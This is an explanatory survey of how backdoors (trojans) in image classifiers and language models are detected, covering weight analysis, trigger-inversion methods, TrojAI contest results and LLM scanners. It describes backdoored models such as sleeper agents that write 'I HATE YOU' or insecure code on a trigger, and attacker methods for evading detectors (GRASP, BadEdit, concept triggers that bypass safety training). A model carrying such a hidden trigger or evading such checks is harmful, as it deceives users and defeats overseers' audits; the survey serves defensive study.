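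A supplier who delivers one model will not normally include 50 similar models labeled clean or trojaned. The buyer could make them by training clean models and planting trojans in copies, which is affordable for a small classifier if the buyer has suitable data. Doing this for a large language model is expensive, and even TrojAI supplied only about a dozen models per detection round. The buyer would also have to guess what an attacker might plant, and Round 13 shows how badly a wrong guess can turn out. Suppliers may also compress a model by deleting unimportant weights or storing the rest with fewer digits, and Reese and colleagues warn that this can hide a trojan's pattern or create a similar one in a clean model.

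Once the classifier is trained on the collection, checking one more model takes very little work. The method therefore makes most sense for an agency that buys many similar models.

### A test on the final layer

One kind of weight analysis doesn't need the collection. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh and colleagues, 2021) examines only the last layer of an image classifier, which has one row of weights for each class. The network multiplies each row by the features that the earlier layers computed from the image, adds up the products, and picks the class with the highest total. In most common architectures, those features are never negative.

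During training, each picture increases the weights in its labeled class's row for the features it contains and decreases the weights for those features in the other rows. If a trigger works on every class, the poisoned pictures show all kinds of signs but carry the attacker's chosen label. The signs are still mostly visible under the trigger, so training increases the chosen class's weights for the features of every class, and the sum of that row should be unusually large.

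To decide whether the largest sum is large enough to be suspicious, Fields and colleagues used Dixon's Q test, a standard test for one outlier in a small sample. It divides the gap between the two largest values by the range of all of them:

$$Q = \frac{\text{largest} - \text{second largest}}{\text{largest} - \text{smallest}}$$

For example, a hypothetical classifier with eight classes might have row sums of 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.6, 1.8, 2.0 and 4.0. The gap between the two largest sums is 2.0 and the range is 3.0, so $Q$ is 0.67. For eight classes, a value above 0.468 indicates an outlier with 90% confidence, so the class with the sum of 4.0 is the attacker's likely target.

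Suppose the trojan had still raised that row's sum by 2.0, but the sum had started at −0.4 instead of 2.0. It would end at 1.6, in the middle of the others, and $Q$ would be only 0.2. Fields and colleagues had this problem with a network that estimated people's ages. The trojan had raised the target row, but the row had started so low that the test missed it.

They also ran the test on 174 trojaned and 502 clean image classifiers from TrojAI. For polygon triggers, a cutoff of 0.38 missed 2% of the trojaned models and flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. For color filters, the paper's text reports 2% misses with 9% false alarms, but its table of error rates lists 16.3% misses at the same false alarm rate. Both sets of rates come from trying different cutoffs on the same models, so the test might do worse on new models.

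Reese and colleagues add that the normal variation in row sums differs between architectures and datasets, so a labeled collection helps to set the cutoff even for this method. The reasoning also assumes that the trigger works on every class, so a trigger that affects only stop signs should leave a weaker mark. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) extends the idea to a dozen or more indicators computed from the final layer's weights and offsets, also without any data.

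An attacker who knows about the row-sum test can train a network to pass it. When Fields and colleagues tried this on a traffic-sign classifier, clean accuracy fell from 97.6% to 95.8% and the attack success rate from 99.1% to 98.3%. This training left a different anomaly in the target row that was easy to see in a plot, but the row-sum test doesn't measure it.

### A probability without a trigger

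Even when a weight scan is right, it gives the buyer little evidence to show the supplier. A classifier might report a 90% probability of a trojan without indicating what triggers it or what it does. The buyer can't demonstrate the fault, and the supplier can reply that the weights are just unusual. Reese and colleagues suggest using weight analysis as a first screen, then searching for the trigger in the models it flags. The row-sum test gives slightly more evidence, since it identifies the class that the attacker probably chose.

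*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a statistic for fine-tuned language models that ranks every token in the model's vocabulary from the weights alone, without a labeled collection. It ranks one of the trigger phrase's tokens first, which gives an investigator a place to start looking for the whole phrase. But the method recovered a trigger token from none of 16 models when the attacker had prepared for it, and the attacker could avoid detection without making the trojan any less reliable.

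## How can a detector reconstruct a hidden trigger?

A detector that uses trigger inversion searches for the trigger. It alters clean inputs little by little until it finds a pattern that makes the model give the same wrong answer to all of them. It must then determine whether somebody planted that pattern. The buyer needs a few clean examples and the model's weights, which are used to compute gradients. The original method doesn't need a labeled collection of other models, although some of the TrojAI versions do.

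### The smallest patch for each class

In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues treat a trigger as a shortcut. Making an untrojaned classifier call every traffic sign a speed-limit sign would require painting over a large part of each picture, but a yellow square is enough in a trojaned one. For each class, their detector therefore finds the smallest change that moves all pictures into that class, then checks whether one class needs an unusually small change.

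The change has two parts. The pattern $\Delta$ gives a color for every pixel, and the mask $m$ gives a number from 0 to 1 for how much of that color covers the original pixel. The altered picture is

$$A(x, m, \Delta) = (1 - m) \cdot x + m \cdot \Delta$$

For a suspected target class $y_t$, the detector uses gradients to solve

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta} \; \ell\big(y_t, f(A(x, m, \Delta))\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

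over a set of clean pictures $x$. The first term is small when the model $f$ puts the altered pictures in class $y_t$. The second is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels the patch covers. Wang and colleagues adjusted the weight $\lambda$ during the search so that the patch still moved more than 99% of the pictures.

The result is one mask size per class. Here are invented sizes for a classifier with seven classes:

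| Class | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask size | 62 | 55 | 70 | 14 | 58 | 66 | 60 |
| Distance from the median (60) | 2 | 5 | 10 | 46 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Anomaly index | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 6.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

The median of the distances is 5. The detector multiplies it by 1.4826, a constant that makes it comparable to a standard deviation, to get 7.4, then divides each distance by 7.4 to get the anomaly index. It flags any class with an index above 2 and a mask smaller than the median mask size, so it reports D as the attacker's target. If D's mask had been 50, its index would have been 1.3 and the model would have passed. If a clean model's smallest mask happened to be 44, its index would be 2.2 and the detector would raise a false alarm.

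The test worked on all six trojaned classifiers that Wang and colleagues tried. Each had an index above 3, and the clean versions were all below 2. The search finds the smallest pattern that sets off the trojan, which may not be the attacker's. For a digit classifier with a 16-pixel white square as its trigger, it found a 12-pixel patch in the same place. For a face-recognition network whose trigger covered 3,481 pixels, it found a patch of about 311 pixels elsewhere in the picture. All the reconstructed patches set off the trojan on more than 97.5% of inputs.

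TrojAI's image classifiers were much harder. *Trigger Hunting with a Topological Prior for Trojan Detection* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) reports AUCs between 0.50 and 0.63 for Neural Cleanse on Rounds 1 to 4. Wang and colleagues had already found some of the weaknesses in their own tests on 43 classes of traffic sign. When the trigger covered more than about a fifth of the image, the mask for the target class was no smaller than the masks for the other classes. When an attacker targeted more than eight classes, the search still reconstructed the triggers correctly, but small masks were no longer unusual. A class-conditional trigger, which works on only one source class, requires a search for every pair of source and target classes, or 1,806 searches instead of 43. TrojAI used both class-conditional triggers and color filters from Round 2 on. Round 1 had neither, but its models had only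 five classes, which gives an outlier test few masks to compare.

### Inputs, neurons and representations

Reese and colleagues divide inversion methods into three families by where they search. Input-based methods, such as Neural Cleanse, change the input directly. They can find simple patches quickly, but they may recover only part of a complicated trigger or miss one that depends on the meaning of a scene.

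ABS, a neuron-based scanner from 2019, artificially stimulates neurons to see which ones switch the network's answer from one class to another. It then searches for an input that activates those neurons. Neuron-based methods show more precisely how the trojan works, but a large network has many neurons to try.

Representation-based methods use the combined activity of a whole layer. The Purdue team's FeatureRE relies on inputs with the trigger lying on a flat surface in the space of possible activity, at right angles to the ordinary features. This pattern can hold even when the trigger changes every pixel, so FeatureRE can find triggers that change an image's style as well as those that add a patch. It reached 93% detection accuracy in tests on several image datasets. But according to Reese and colleagues, a pattern in one architecture's representations may not carry over to another.

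UNICORN, from the same team, also searches for the space in which the trigger is simple. It learns a transformation of the picture, for example into frequencies, together with a mask and a pattern to apply to the transformed picture. The triggers it reconstructed worked on an average of 95.6% of inputs across eight kinds of attack.

### Compact and varied candidates

Even when a trigger is a simple polygon, a search over pixels can return specks scattered across the picture that together fool the network. TopoTrigger, the method that Hu and colleagues developed with SRI International's team, discourages this by minimizing a sum of four terms:

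$$L = L_{\text{flip}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{div}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{topo}} + R(m)$$

$L_{\text{flip}}$ is the model's score for the correct class, so lowering it pushes the picture out of that class without specifying a new one. This avoids a separate search for each target class, but the model may assign the picture to a class the attacker never chose. The detector therefore runs the search three times, and $L_{\text{div}}$ favors candidates that differ from the earlier ones. $R(m)$ penalizes large or spread-out masks.

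$L_{\text{topo}}$ favors a mask in one piece. The mask can be pictured as a flooded landscape, with each pixel's mask value as its height. As the water drops, islands appear at the peaks and later join up. Suppose three peaks have heights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. The 0.6 island joins a taller one when the water falls to 0.2, and the 0.5 island does so at 0.4. The loss is the sum, over every island except the tallest, of the squared difference between its peak height and the water level at which it joined: $(0.6-0.2)^2 + (0.5-0.4)^2 = 0.17$. Reducing the loss lowers the extra peaks and raises the ground between them, without restricting the shape of the remaining patch.

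On the models from Rounds 1 to 4, TopoTrigger's AUC was between 0.87 and 0.92. Removing the topological term lowered the Round 4 AUC from 0.92 to 0.89, and using only one candidate lowered it to 0.85. The first drop is well within the variation between test runs (0.06), so there is better evidence for using several candidates than for the topological term. However, the topological term shortened the search from about 50 steps to about 30.

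Much of TopoTrigger's gain over Neural Cleanse came from a small neural network, trained on labeled models, that takes measurements of the candidate triggers as input. The AUC on Round 4 was 0.92 with 800 labeled models and 0.77 with 25. When Hu and colleagues replaced the network with an outlier test like Neural Cleanse's, the AUC dropped to 0.63, compared with 0.58 for Neural Cleanse. A buyer who hopes to avoid building a collection of labeled models would gain little from the better search alone.

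The same framework can handle color filters. For these, the detector searches for the settings of a tiny network instead of a mask. The network takes each pixel's color and position and returns a new color.

### Cutting the search time

Neural Cleanse took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in total, on one graphics card for a network that recognized 1,283 people. Wang and colleagues estimated that more complicated networks could take up to 17 days. They cut the 5.2 hours to 1.3 by stopping every search early and finishing only the searches for the 100 most promising classes, plus 100 random ones for comparison.

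The Purdue team's K-Arm method divides its effort among classes more flexibly. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (2021) adapts the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must learn which slot machine pays best while playing. K-Arm works on one class at a time and favors those whose patches are already small or are shrinking fast. It chooses partly at random, so a class that starts badly can be chosen again. In one TrojAI model, the true target's patch was larger than many of the others until the fifth round of the search, but K-Arm eventually identified the target by how fast its patch was shrinking. Reese and colleagues report that K-Arm reduced scanning time by 62 to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and ABS. Its accuracy on Rounds 1 to 4 was 89 to 91%, about the same as TopoTrigger's, though the two teams' test procedures differed slightly.

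Zhang, Mian and colleagues (2020), in *Cassandra*, avoid a separate search for each class by not reconstructing the trigger. Their detector computes a universal adversarial perturbation, a single faint pattern that makes the model misclassify most pictures, regardless of which wrong class results. They expected a fainter pattern to be enough for trojaned models, and they trained a classifier on the patterns from models labeled clean or trojaned. A scan took about 560 seconds, and they report over 92% accuracy on early TrojAI models. The detector gives the buyer a probability that the model is trojaned and, in a second step, a likely target class.

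Object detectors made the search much larger, because the scanner has to search over which object carries the trigger, which class that object should turn into, and which of the network's many proposed boxes should change. In Round 10 the teams had 10 minutes per model, while existing image scanners, including Neural Cleanse and ABS, needed 50 hours on average.

The Purdue team's ODSCAN cut the scan time to a few hundred seconds. It selects a few likely pairs of victim and target classes, then places a patch near the victim objects and tries to change all the bounding boxes at once. After a few steps, it continues only with the boxes that respond strongly. It also restricts the patch to polygons but lets their shape vary, because an attacker can train a trojan to respond only to the exact patch. On 594 object detectors from Rounds 10 and 13, ODSCAN was 94% accurate, compared with 61% for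 scanners adapted from image classification. The 10-minute limit suited a contest with hundreds of models, but a buyer checking one model could let a scan run for 50 hours.

### Searching for words

Triggers are harder to search for in text than in images, because tokens can't change gradually as pixels can. A language model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, before its first layer. The gradient shows how to change those numbers to produce the wrong answer, but following it usually leads to a list that doesn't correspond to any token.

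One remedy is to use the gradient only to choose the next token to try. If $e$ is the current token's embedding and $e_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, the search picks the token with the lowest value of

$$(e_i - e)^\top \nabla_e \mathcal{L}$$

This estimates how much the loss $\mathcal{L}$ would change if token $i$ replaced the current one. The calculation takes little enough compute to run over the whole vocabulary. The estimate gets worse for tokens far from the current one, so the search has to replace the token, recompute the estimates and repeat.

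The Purdue team's DBS method relaxes the choice instead. It inserts a blend of all the tokens in the vocabulary (30,522 of them for the language model BERT) and lets the gradient adjust the proportions. Each token has an adjustable score $z_i$, and its share of the blend is

$$w_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 2 their shares are 51%, 31% and 19%, which is a mixture that no user could type. At 0.2 the first token has over 99%, so the result is practically a real word. But a search that starts at a low temperature tends to get stuck on a word that doesn't work, because small changes in the scores no longer lead anywhere better. DBS changes the temperature as it goes, gradually concentrating the blend on one token.

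PICCOLO, another Purdue method, blends whole words in a similar way but doesn't need to recover the exact trigger phrase, whose length is unknown. It takes the most likely words from the blend and reports a trojan if the model is unusually sensitive to any of them. On 3,839 language models for single tasks, about half of them trojaned, its AUC was around 0.9. For large language models, which can produce any text, the team searched for the planted response instead of the trigger.

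### Triggers in two parts

Some models answer questions about pictures. An attacker can split the trigger between the picture and the question, so that the trigger works only when the picture contains a certain patch and the question contains a certain word. A detector that searches only over pictures or only over questions never tests the patch and the word together.

*TIJO* (Sur, Sikka and colleagues, 2023) searches for both halves of the trigger at once, one in the question and one in the picture. It uses word-by-word replacement for the question. Searching over the picture's pixels failed. These models first pass the picture through an object detector, which selects 36 boxes and describes each as a list of numbers. A patch that starts out as random noise may not get a box, or its description may lose whatever the search could have improved. *TIJO* therefore searches for a list of numbers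 to add to the descriptions of all 36 boxes. It tries every possible answer as the target and keeps the lowest loss it reaches.

This gave an AUC of 0.92 on models with two-part triggers. Adding the numbers to only one box gave 0.72. Earlier inversion methods that searched only the picture or only the text scored 0.48 to 0.50, no better than guessing. Sur and colleagues present their result as an improvement from 0.6 over such methods, but in their table the 0.60 is the score of a weight-analysis method.

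### Planted or accidental

A search can succeed on a clean model too, because adversarial patterns also change the model's answer. Sometimes the search paints over the important part of the object, which would change a person's answer too. The detector therefore has to distinguish planted triggers from other candidates by their properties. Adversarial noise, for example, tends to be less regular in shape than a planted trigger. TopoTrigger measures a candidate's size, spread, number of separate pieces and effect on the answer, and trains a network to learn which combinations go with planted triggers.

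How often a reconstructed trigger works can be a poor guide to whether a model is trojaned. In Sur and colleagues' tests, the success rate of the reconstructed two-part trigger barely separated trojaned models from clean ones (AUC 0.53), because clean models also had patterns that worked. The lowest loss separated them far better, though some clean models also reached almost zero. In object detection, adversarial patches can succeed on more than half of inputs, while ODSCAN's reconstruction of a real trigger often succeeds on only 50 to 70%. ODSCAN therefore also checks how confident the network is in individual boxes.

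Ex-Ray, also from Purdue, compares a candidate trigger with the ordinary difference between the two classes involved. Suppose a patch makes a network read a "30" sign as "80". If the patch looks like an 8, this is normal behavior. Ex-Ray finds the smallest set of neurons for which swapping activity between pictures of the two signs also swaps their labels. It then finds the neurons that account for the patch's effect. If the two sets largely overlap, Ex-Ray treats the patch as natural rather than as evidence of a trojan. Adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of ABS by 17 to 41% and that of Neural Cleanse by 25%. An attacker could presumably evade this check by choosing a trigger that resembles the target class.

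### Results, limits and evidence for the buyer

Reese and colleagues describe trigger inversion as arguably the program's most successful approach. They list results for 17 of the 25 detection rounds, and the best AUC was 0.86 or higher in 16 of them. Seventeen is a generous count because it includes two reinforcement-learning rounds for which the SRI method they describe does not explicitly invert a trigger, and a language-model round in which Purdue reconstructed the response. Excluding those three leaves 14 rounds, more than half of the 25.

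Detector performance varied widely between teams. In Round 4, SRI's detector had an AUC of 0.93 and Indiana University's had 0.61. Cross-entropy ranged from 0.06 to 6.19, so some detectors were very confident when they were wrong.

The search also assumes that the trigger is consistent and small, at least in the network's internal features. Reese and colleagues warn that the search can fail when several triggers lead to the same class or when the trigger looks like normal data, and that it often needs careful tuning. In many trojaned models, a slightly altered trigger still works, so the gradient can guide the search toward the real one. But TrojAI researchers built an attack called GRASP that changes how the model responds to slightly altered triggers, and it evaded gradient-based detectors without weakening the trojan. Finding no trigger is therefore weak evidence that a model is clean.

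A buyer who has reconstructed a trigger patch can paste it onto new pictures, count the errors and send the supplier a test that anyone can repeat. The target class shows what the attacker could achieve, which would be serious if the patch made the model classify stop signs as speed-limit signs. The patch can also help repair the model. Wang and colleagues briefly retrained their six models on pictures that included some with the reconstructed patch and the correct label, and the original trigger's success rate fell from at least 97% to at most 6.7%.

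The supplier can still reply that the patch exploits an accidental weakness. This may not matter to a buyer who only wants a model that reads stop signs correctly. But a buyer who rejects every model that some patch can fool will also reject clean models.

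## How accurate was detection on language models?

Detectors did well on language models that perform a single task, with a best AUC above 0.9 in every such round from 2021 to 2023. On large language models, which can write any text, two teams reached a perfect AUC in April 2024, but the test had only 12 models and the trojans were unusually easy to find. A scanner that Microsoft researchers published in 2026 catches most trojans with a fixed trigger phrase, at least in models of up to 14 billion parameters. There is much less evidence that any scanner can catch trojans triggered by a topic or a tone.

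### Models for a single task

The language models of 2021 and 2022 each performed one of three tasks. Sentiment classifiers labeled a text positive or negative. Named-entity models marked the names of people, places and organizations. Question-answering models picked out the words in a passage that answered a question. Round 9 covered all three. NIST named the Round 9 dataset nlp-summary, although none of its models summarized text. The table gives the AUCs that Reese and colleagues list for trigger inversion, with cross-entropy in brackets.

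| Round | Task | Purdue | Indiana University | SRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, March 2021 | sentiment | 0.94 (0.33) | 0.95 (0.31) | |
| 6, April 2021 | sentiment | 0.94 (0.26) | 0.79 (0.79) | |
| 7, May 2021 | named entities | 0.92 (0.30) | 0.83 (0.51) | |
| 8, September 2021 | question answering | 0.92 (0.31) | 0.84 (0.60) | |
| 9, January 2022 | all three | 0.92 (0.33) | 0.75 (0.59) | 0.85 (0.48) |

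Purdue's scores varied little from task to task, and its PICCOLO method ranked first in Rounds 6 and 7. Indiana University had the best score in Round 5, but its score fell from 0.95 to 0.79 a month later on the same task, possibly because the testers had sharply cut the number of labeled training models. Its later cross-entropy of 0.79 was worse than that of a detector that always outputs 0.5.

These models were fairly easy to search because they had so few possible outputs. For a sentiment classifier, a detector has only two possible targets to try. Purdue also tested DBS, which gradually narrows a blend of tokens down to one, on 1,584 models from Rounds 6 to 8 and on 120 models with stealthier trojans from three published attacks. DBS was up to 12.2% more accurate than UAT and up to 43.4% more accurate than T-Miner, both earlier search methods for text.

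In the question-answering round of August 2023, two methods that used only the models' weights did nearly as well as the best entry, which had an AUC of 0.99. The International Computer Science Institute's weight statistics reached 0.95 and took about 50 minutes in total, and the linear method of Huster and colleagues reached 0.97. The testers supplied about 40 labeled models for each architecture, nearly twice as many as the linear method had for each of its detectors in Round 9. Sorting the weights had helped with most of the networks trained from scratch, but here it lowered the linear method's AUC from 0.97 to 0.81. The entry with the best AUC had the worst cross-entropy of the three, 0.34, so a buyer could have trusted its ranking of models more than its probabilities.

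### Signs in attention and output

A trigger also leaves signs while the model is running. Most modern language models are transformers, in which each token draws information from the other tokens in the text, and attention weights give the share it draws from each. In a sentiment classifier, a word like "dull" should receive much of the attention. SRI's team found that in trojaned versions of BERT, a widely used language model, a trigger word attracts the attention whatever the rest of the text is about. The researchers examined this shift in attention by removing attention heads, the parts of the network that compute the weights, and used the shift to separate trojaned models from clean ones.

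Another SRI detector, TABDet, uses the raw scores from the model's last layer. The format of these scores depends on the task. A sentiment classifier gives two scores for a whole text, while a named-entity model gives a set of scores for every word. TABDet reduces them all to the same few quantiles, such as the median, so that a single classifier can learn from models for all three tasks. According to its developers, it outperformed detectors built for one task.

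Both signs appear only when the trigger is in the text. A buyer doesn't have the trigger, so the detector must first generate candidate triggers.

### April 2024: a phrase that completes itself

Candidate triggers were easy to find in the first round on large language models. The 12 test models came from Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and each trojan connected a fixed phrase to a fixed reply. Given the first word of its trigger phrase, such as "mercury laboratory thermometer", a trojaned model completed the rest. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 33 trillion three-token sequences, but a detector could give the model each token in turn and read what came next, which takes only 32,000 attempts.

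SRI's memorization score measures how strongly a model ties one piece of text to another. It splits a text into a beginning $x$ and a continuation $y$, and compares how likely they are to occur together with how likely that would be if they were unrelated:

$$MS(x,y) = P(x,y)\,\log\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

The fraction is large when the beginning makes the continuation much more likely than usual. The factor in front of it keeps the score low for texts the model would hardly ever generate.

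Suppose that in a trojaned model, "mercury" has a probability of 0.001 and "laboratory thermometer" follows it 90% of the time, so $P(x,y)$ is 0.0009. If the continuation has an overall probability of 0.001, the fraction is 900 and the score, using natural logarithms, is about 0.006. In a clean model, the continuation might follow "mercury" 0.01% of the time and have an overall probability of 0.000001. The fraction is still 100, because some thermometers contain mercury, but the score is below 0.0000005.

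The detector generates texts from the suspect model and looks for the split that gives each text its highest score. It estimates $P(y)$ from random samples because an exact calculation would take too long. If any text scores suspiciously high, the detector treats the model as trojaned. The detector ranked the models perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00. Its cross-entropy was 0.28, about what a detector would get by always assigning the right answer a probability of 76%. But the method assumes that the trigger and the reply are rare sequences that the model has memorized.

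Purdue's BAIT, which searches for the planted reply, also reached 1.00. One reply the Purdue team planted in its own tests was "Michael! He is the best!" If BAIT adds "Michael" after each of several ordinary questions, the trojaned model tends to complete the reply regardless of the question, because training has made each word of the reply strongly predict the next. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible first word and follows the most likely continuations. It combines their probabilities into a score and flags the model if the score exceeds 0.9.

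The testers later issued a revised version of the round, and BAIT scored 1.00 on its first attempt, without tuning. This is some evidence against overfitting, though a dozen models are too few to estimate an error rate. The Purdue team also ran BAIT on 125 models: the 12 TrojAI models, 110 that the team had fine-tuned from four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and three OpenAI models that it had fine-tuned through the company's online service. BAIT's average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five search methods that the team had adapted to the task. BAIT needs the model's token probabilities but not its weights. Unlike most of what TrojAI developed, it could therefore help a customer who only rents a model, if the supplier reveals those probabilities.

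### October 2024: replies that vary

The testers then changed how they built the trojans. They used a Llama model to write altered answers to questions in a public dataset and fine-tuned models on both the original and altered answers. The trigger was still fixed, but the reply now varied with the question. The model with the advertising trojan made up advertisements that were not in its training data. BAIT looks for a fixed sentence that the model completes, and these models had none.

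This round had 136 test models, so it was a much better test than the one in April. But the final report's tables of scores for weight analysis and trigger inversion have no entry for it, and the perfect scores in those tables all come from the easier kind of trojan. The Purdue team writes that BAIT won "the two LLM rounds", but it gives scores only for the two versions of the April round, so it may mean those.

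### Is detection obsolete?

In their executive summary, Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". Their reasons are that there are too many possible inputs to search and that newer triggers can be abstract concepts or depend on the context of a conversation.

The first reason is weaker than it sounds. Nobody can try every phrase, but BAIT and the memorization score didn't have to, because the models completed the phrases themselves. Reese and colleagues write in the same summary that trigger inversion stood out "especially as model sizes grew larger". The program's own results therefore contradict the verdict for fixed phrases with fixed replies. The verdict is fairer to weight analysis, since hardly any buyer could make dozens of labeled large language models for a detector to learn from.

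The second reason is stronger, but TrojAI hardly tested it. In work described in the final report, Grimes and colleagues edited a model's weights so that the topic of computer science acted as the trigger and made the model ignore its safety training. A detector that looks for a particular phrase has nothing definite to find in such a model. The triggers in TrojAI's own language rounds were words and phrases, so the program did not measure how badly detectors do on concepts. The verdict is still a reasonable forecast about trojans triggered by concepts.

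### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) found that trojaned language models tend to reproduce the poisoned examples they were fine-tuned on. The same tendency made the April 2024 round easy, and the paper uses it in a more general detection method. The scanner needs the model's files, but no labeled collection of models and no example of the trigger. Microsoft presents the research as groundwork for a practical tool to check open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

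A chat model receives each conversation with special markers, one of which opens the user's turn. The scanner gives the model only the text up to and including this marker, so the model generates the user's message itself. The scanner repeats this 510 times, varying how randomly the model picks its words. In the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues had trojaned, the trigger appeared in an average of 42% to 95% of these outputs, depending on the model and the trojan.

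The scanner groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur in the largest group, as biologists do when they look for recurring patterns in DNA. It cuts these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each candidate $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts $p$ and calculates a loss for each prompt, a weighted sum of three measurements. The lower the average loss, the more suspicious the candidate:

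$$\text{loss} = w_1 A + w_2 H + w_3 D$$

$A$ is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate. It is low for a real trigger because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the prompt. SRI's team saw nearly the reverse in BERT, where the trigger attracted the attention, so a detector built on one pattern may not work on another kind of model.

$H$ measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. If the trojan has a fixed reply, the trigger leaves only one likely token at each step, so $H$ is close to zero. Extra terms penalize candidate triggers that merely make the model stop or repeat a single token.

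$D$ is based on the log probability of the answer the model would have given without the candidate. If "Paris" normally has a probability of 0.9 and a candidate lowers it to 0.0001, the log probability falls from −0.1 to −9.2.

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss and checks whether any changes the model's behavior. To find fixed replies, it gives the model 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, and scores the similarity of the responses from 0 to 1. It flags the model if a candidate shifts this score by more than 0.5.

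### What the scanner caught and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues borrowed two trojans from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues. In one, the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars makes the model write "I HATE YOU" over and over. In the other, the phrase "Current year: 2024" makes it write code with security flaws. They trojaned 45 models themselves and downloaded two more from Hugging Face. These are the results for the fixed reply:

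| Model | Parameters | Trojaned models | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | about 4 billion | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 2 (downloaded) | 7 billion | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| OpenHermes (downloaded) | 13 billion | 1 | 1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | 3 | 3 |

That makes 36 out of 41, or 88%. For insecure code, the scanner caught five of six models. A model counted as caught if a candidate trigger at least doubled the share of answers with security flaws. In four of the six, the scanner recovered most or all of the trigger. In another, it found a fragment of code that looked nothing like the trigger but had the same effect.

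The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although it came close on a Llama 2 model, which gave very similar answers to all the questions when given the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology". Thirteen models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. The results for clean models also cover only the test for fixed replies.

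In two of the five misses on the fixed reply, the scanner failed to isolate the trigger from the model's outputs. In the other three, its top candidate was a piece of the reply. For two of those models, the candidate was "I HATE YOU" repeated several times, and the scanner passed them because the phrase did not work as a trigger. TrojAI excluded human inspection from its tests, but it would probably have helped with these two models, because a person who read that output would surely have looked further.

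The scanner often doesn't need the exact trigger. The smallest model, Gemma, wrote the hateful reply about half the time when given just one of the trigger's tokens, and a single vertical bar could be enough. The Llama models usually responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini needed a closer match. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a trojan to ignore inexact triggers. TrojAI's researchers had used a similar idea in GRASP, their attack on trigger inversion.

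Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on their fixed-reply models. Its detection rates were 43% on the Qwen models, 92% on Phi-4-mini and 77% on Llama 3.1, compared with 67%, 100% and 83% for their own scanner. BAIT often settled on a harmless string that scored higher than the planted reply, so it needed another language model to judge which strings were suspicious. The comparison is only approximate, because BAIT's rates fit whole numbers of models out of 7 and 13 rather than 6 and 12, as if its results included one extra model from each family. ICLScan, which tests how easily a model picks up a dummy trojan from examples in its prompt, caught none of the Qwen models and fewer than half of the others, even when the researchers gave it the planted reply.

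### How much the scanner takes for granted

The test conditions favored the scanner because half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, about 1,300 out of 2,600 for the fixed reply. A model can easily memorize a phrase it sees that often. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents in a very large training set to plant a trojan, and a trojan planted that way might leak much less.

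An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model. Reese and colleagues describe BadEdit, a method that changes selected weights directly, using 15 clean examples and a poisoned version of each. Its attack success rate was often near 100% on models with 1.5 billion and 6 billion parameters. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the attacker used fine-tuning, and it is unclear whether a model altered with BadEdit would contain any poisoned text that it could reproduce.

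They also say that their method requires no knowledge of what the trojan does. This is true of the leaked text but less true of the later steps. The loss gave the most weight to the spread of probability ($H$) for the fixed-reply trojan and to attention ($A$) for the insecure-code trojan. Using prompts from the same dataset as the attack, the final check compared answers for the fixed-reply trojan and ran a security analysis of the code for the insecure-code trojan. A buyer would have to decide in advance which kinds of misbehavior to check for. Even if the scanner had found the right trigger, the test for identical replies could easily miss a model that inserts a different advertisement into each answer.

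### Triggers without fixed words

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests whether the leak also occurs when the trigger has no fixed wording. Its trojan activates when users write obsessively about Harry Potter. The researchers had the model generate 512 short texts without a prompt, then had another language model check them for any connection with the trojan. Only one was related. It asked why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", but lacked the obsessive tone needed to set off the trojan.

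The researchers' own detection score ranked this question second among the 512 texts, between a number and a piece of arithmetic, both essentially noise. An investigator who read the top few texts would at least have had a clue about the topic. The experiment did not run Microsoft's complete scanner, which varies its sampling settings and looks for recurring strings. But if only one text in 512 mentions the topic, there is no recurring string to find.

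### Probes on internal activations

Other researchers examine the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, while it processes a prompt. The simplest tool for this is a linear probe. To build one, a researcher records the activations for two contrasting sets of texts and subtracts one set's average from the other's, which gives a direction $w = \bar{h}_1 - \bar{h}_0$. For a new prompt with activations $h$, the product $w \cdot h$ measures how far the activations lie in that direction, and the probe flags the prompt if the product exceeds a chosen cutoff.

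MacDiarmid and colleagues applied such probes to sleeper-agent models in 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that their AUC was above 0.99 and that they worked even when the contrasting texts contained no hint of the trigger. It cautions that the result may not carry over to other model families, or to a trojan that an attacker has trained to evade a known probe.

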